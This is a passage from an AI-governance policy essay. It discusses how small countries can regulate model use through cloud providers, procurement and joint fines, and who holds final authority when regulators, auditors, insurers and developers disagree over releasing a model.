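Most countries cannot see or stop a training run. Ansari notes that much of the world has effective power only over how people use models. A government in this position can require cloud companies on its territory to identify large customers and to cut off a dangerous model. It can also buy models for public services only from developers that hand over the safety documents they have already prepared for the EU.

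Many of these governments are reluctant to ask for more. Chatham House observes that developing countries mostly want access to chips and models, and that middle powers fear being left behind. A developer could easily leave a small market that imposed harsh terms.

A developer would have less reason to leave if several small markets acted together. In the earlier example, Australia accounted for 2 per cent of the developer's turnover, so a fine of 3 per cent of turnover equalled a year and a half of Australian sales. If five such countries imposed a single joint fine of the same size, it would equal less than four months of their combined sales, and leaving all five would cost the developer 10 per cent of its turnover. The five could also share one team of experts. They would still depend on the American government to stop a training run in California.

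### Who decides when the parties disagree

All of these arrangements are mixtures. Developers helped draft Europe's Code of Practice, private examiners inspect American brokers, and a permit market needs a government to set the cap. The choice between state, market and association still matters because the mixtures differ in who makes the final decision.

If the European Commission thinks a model's safeguards are inadequate and the developer disagrees, the Commission decides, subject to the courts, which makes this state coordination regardless of who drafted the Code. FINRA makes the first decision about a brokerage, but the SEC can reverse it. Illinois's audit law does not let an auditor who criticizes a developer's safeguards take the model off the market. If an insurer refuses cover, the developer can still release the model unless the law requires insurance. Under the Standards Authority's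 current plan, members would be free to reject its advice.

The party with formal authority over a decision may not fully control it. OpenAI had final authority over GPT-5.6 but delayed its general release at officials' request. An overseer with final authority may also have to rely on the developer's own evidence.

Whether a company can keep selling during a dispute also affects both sides' incentives. Anthropic lost revenue while Fable 5 was off the market, whereas Alpine Securities stayed in business during its case. A developer that can keep selling its model during an appeal gains from every delay, but officials have little reason to hurry if the model is already off the market.
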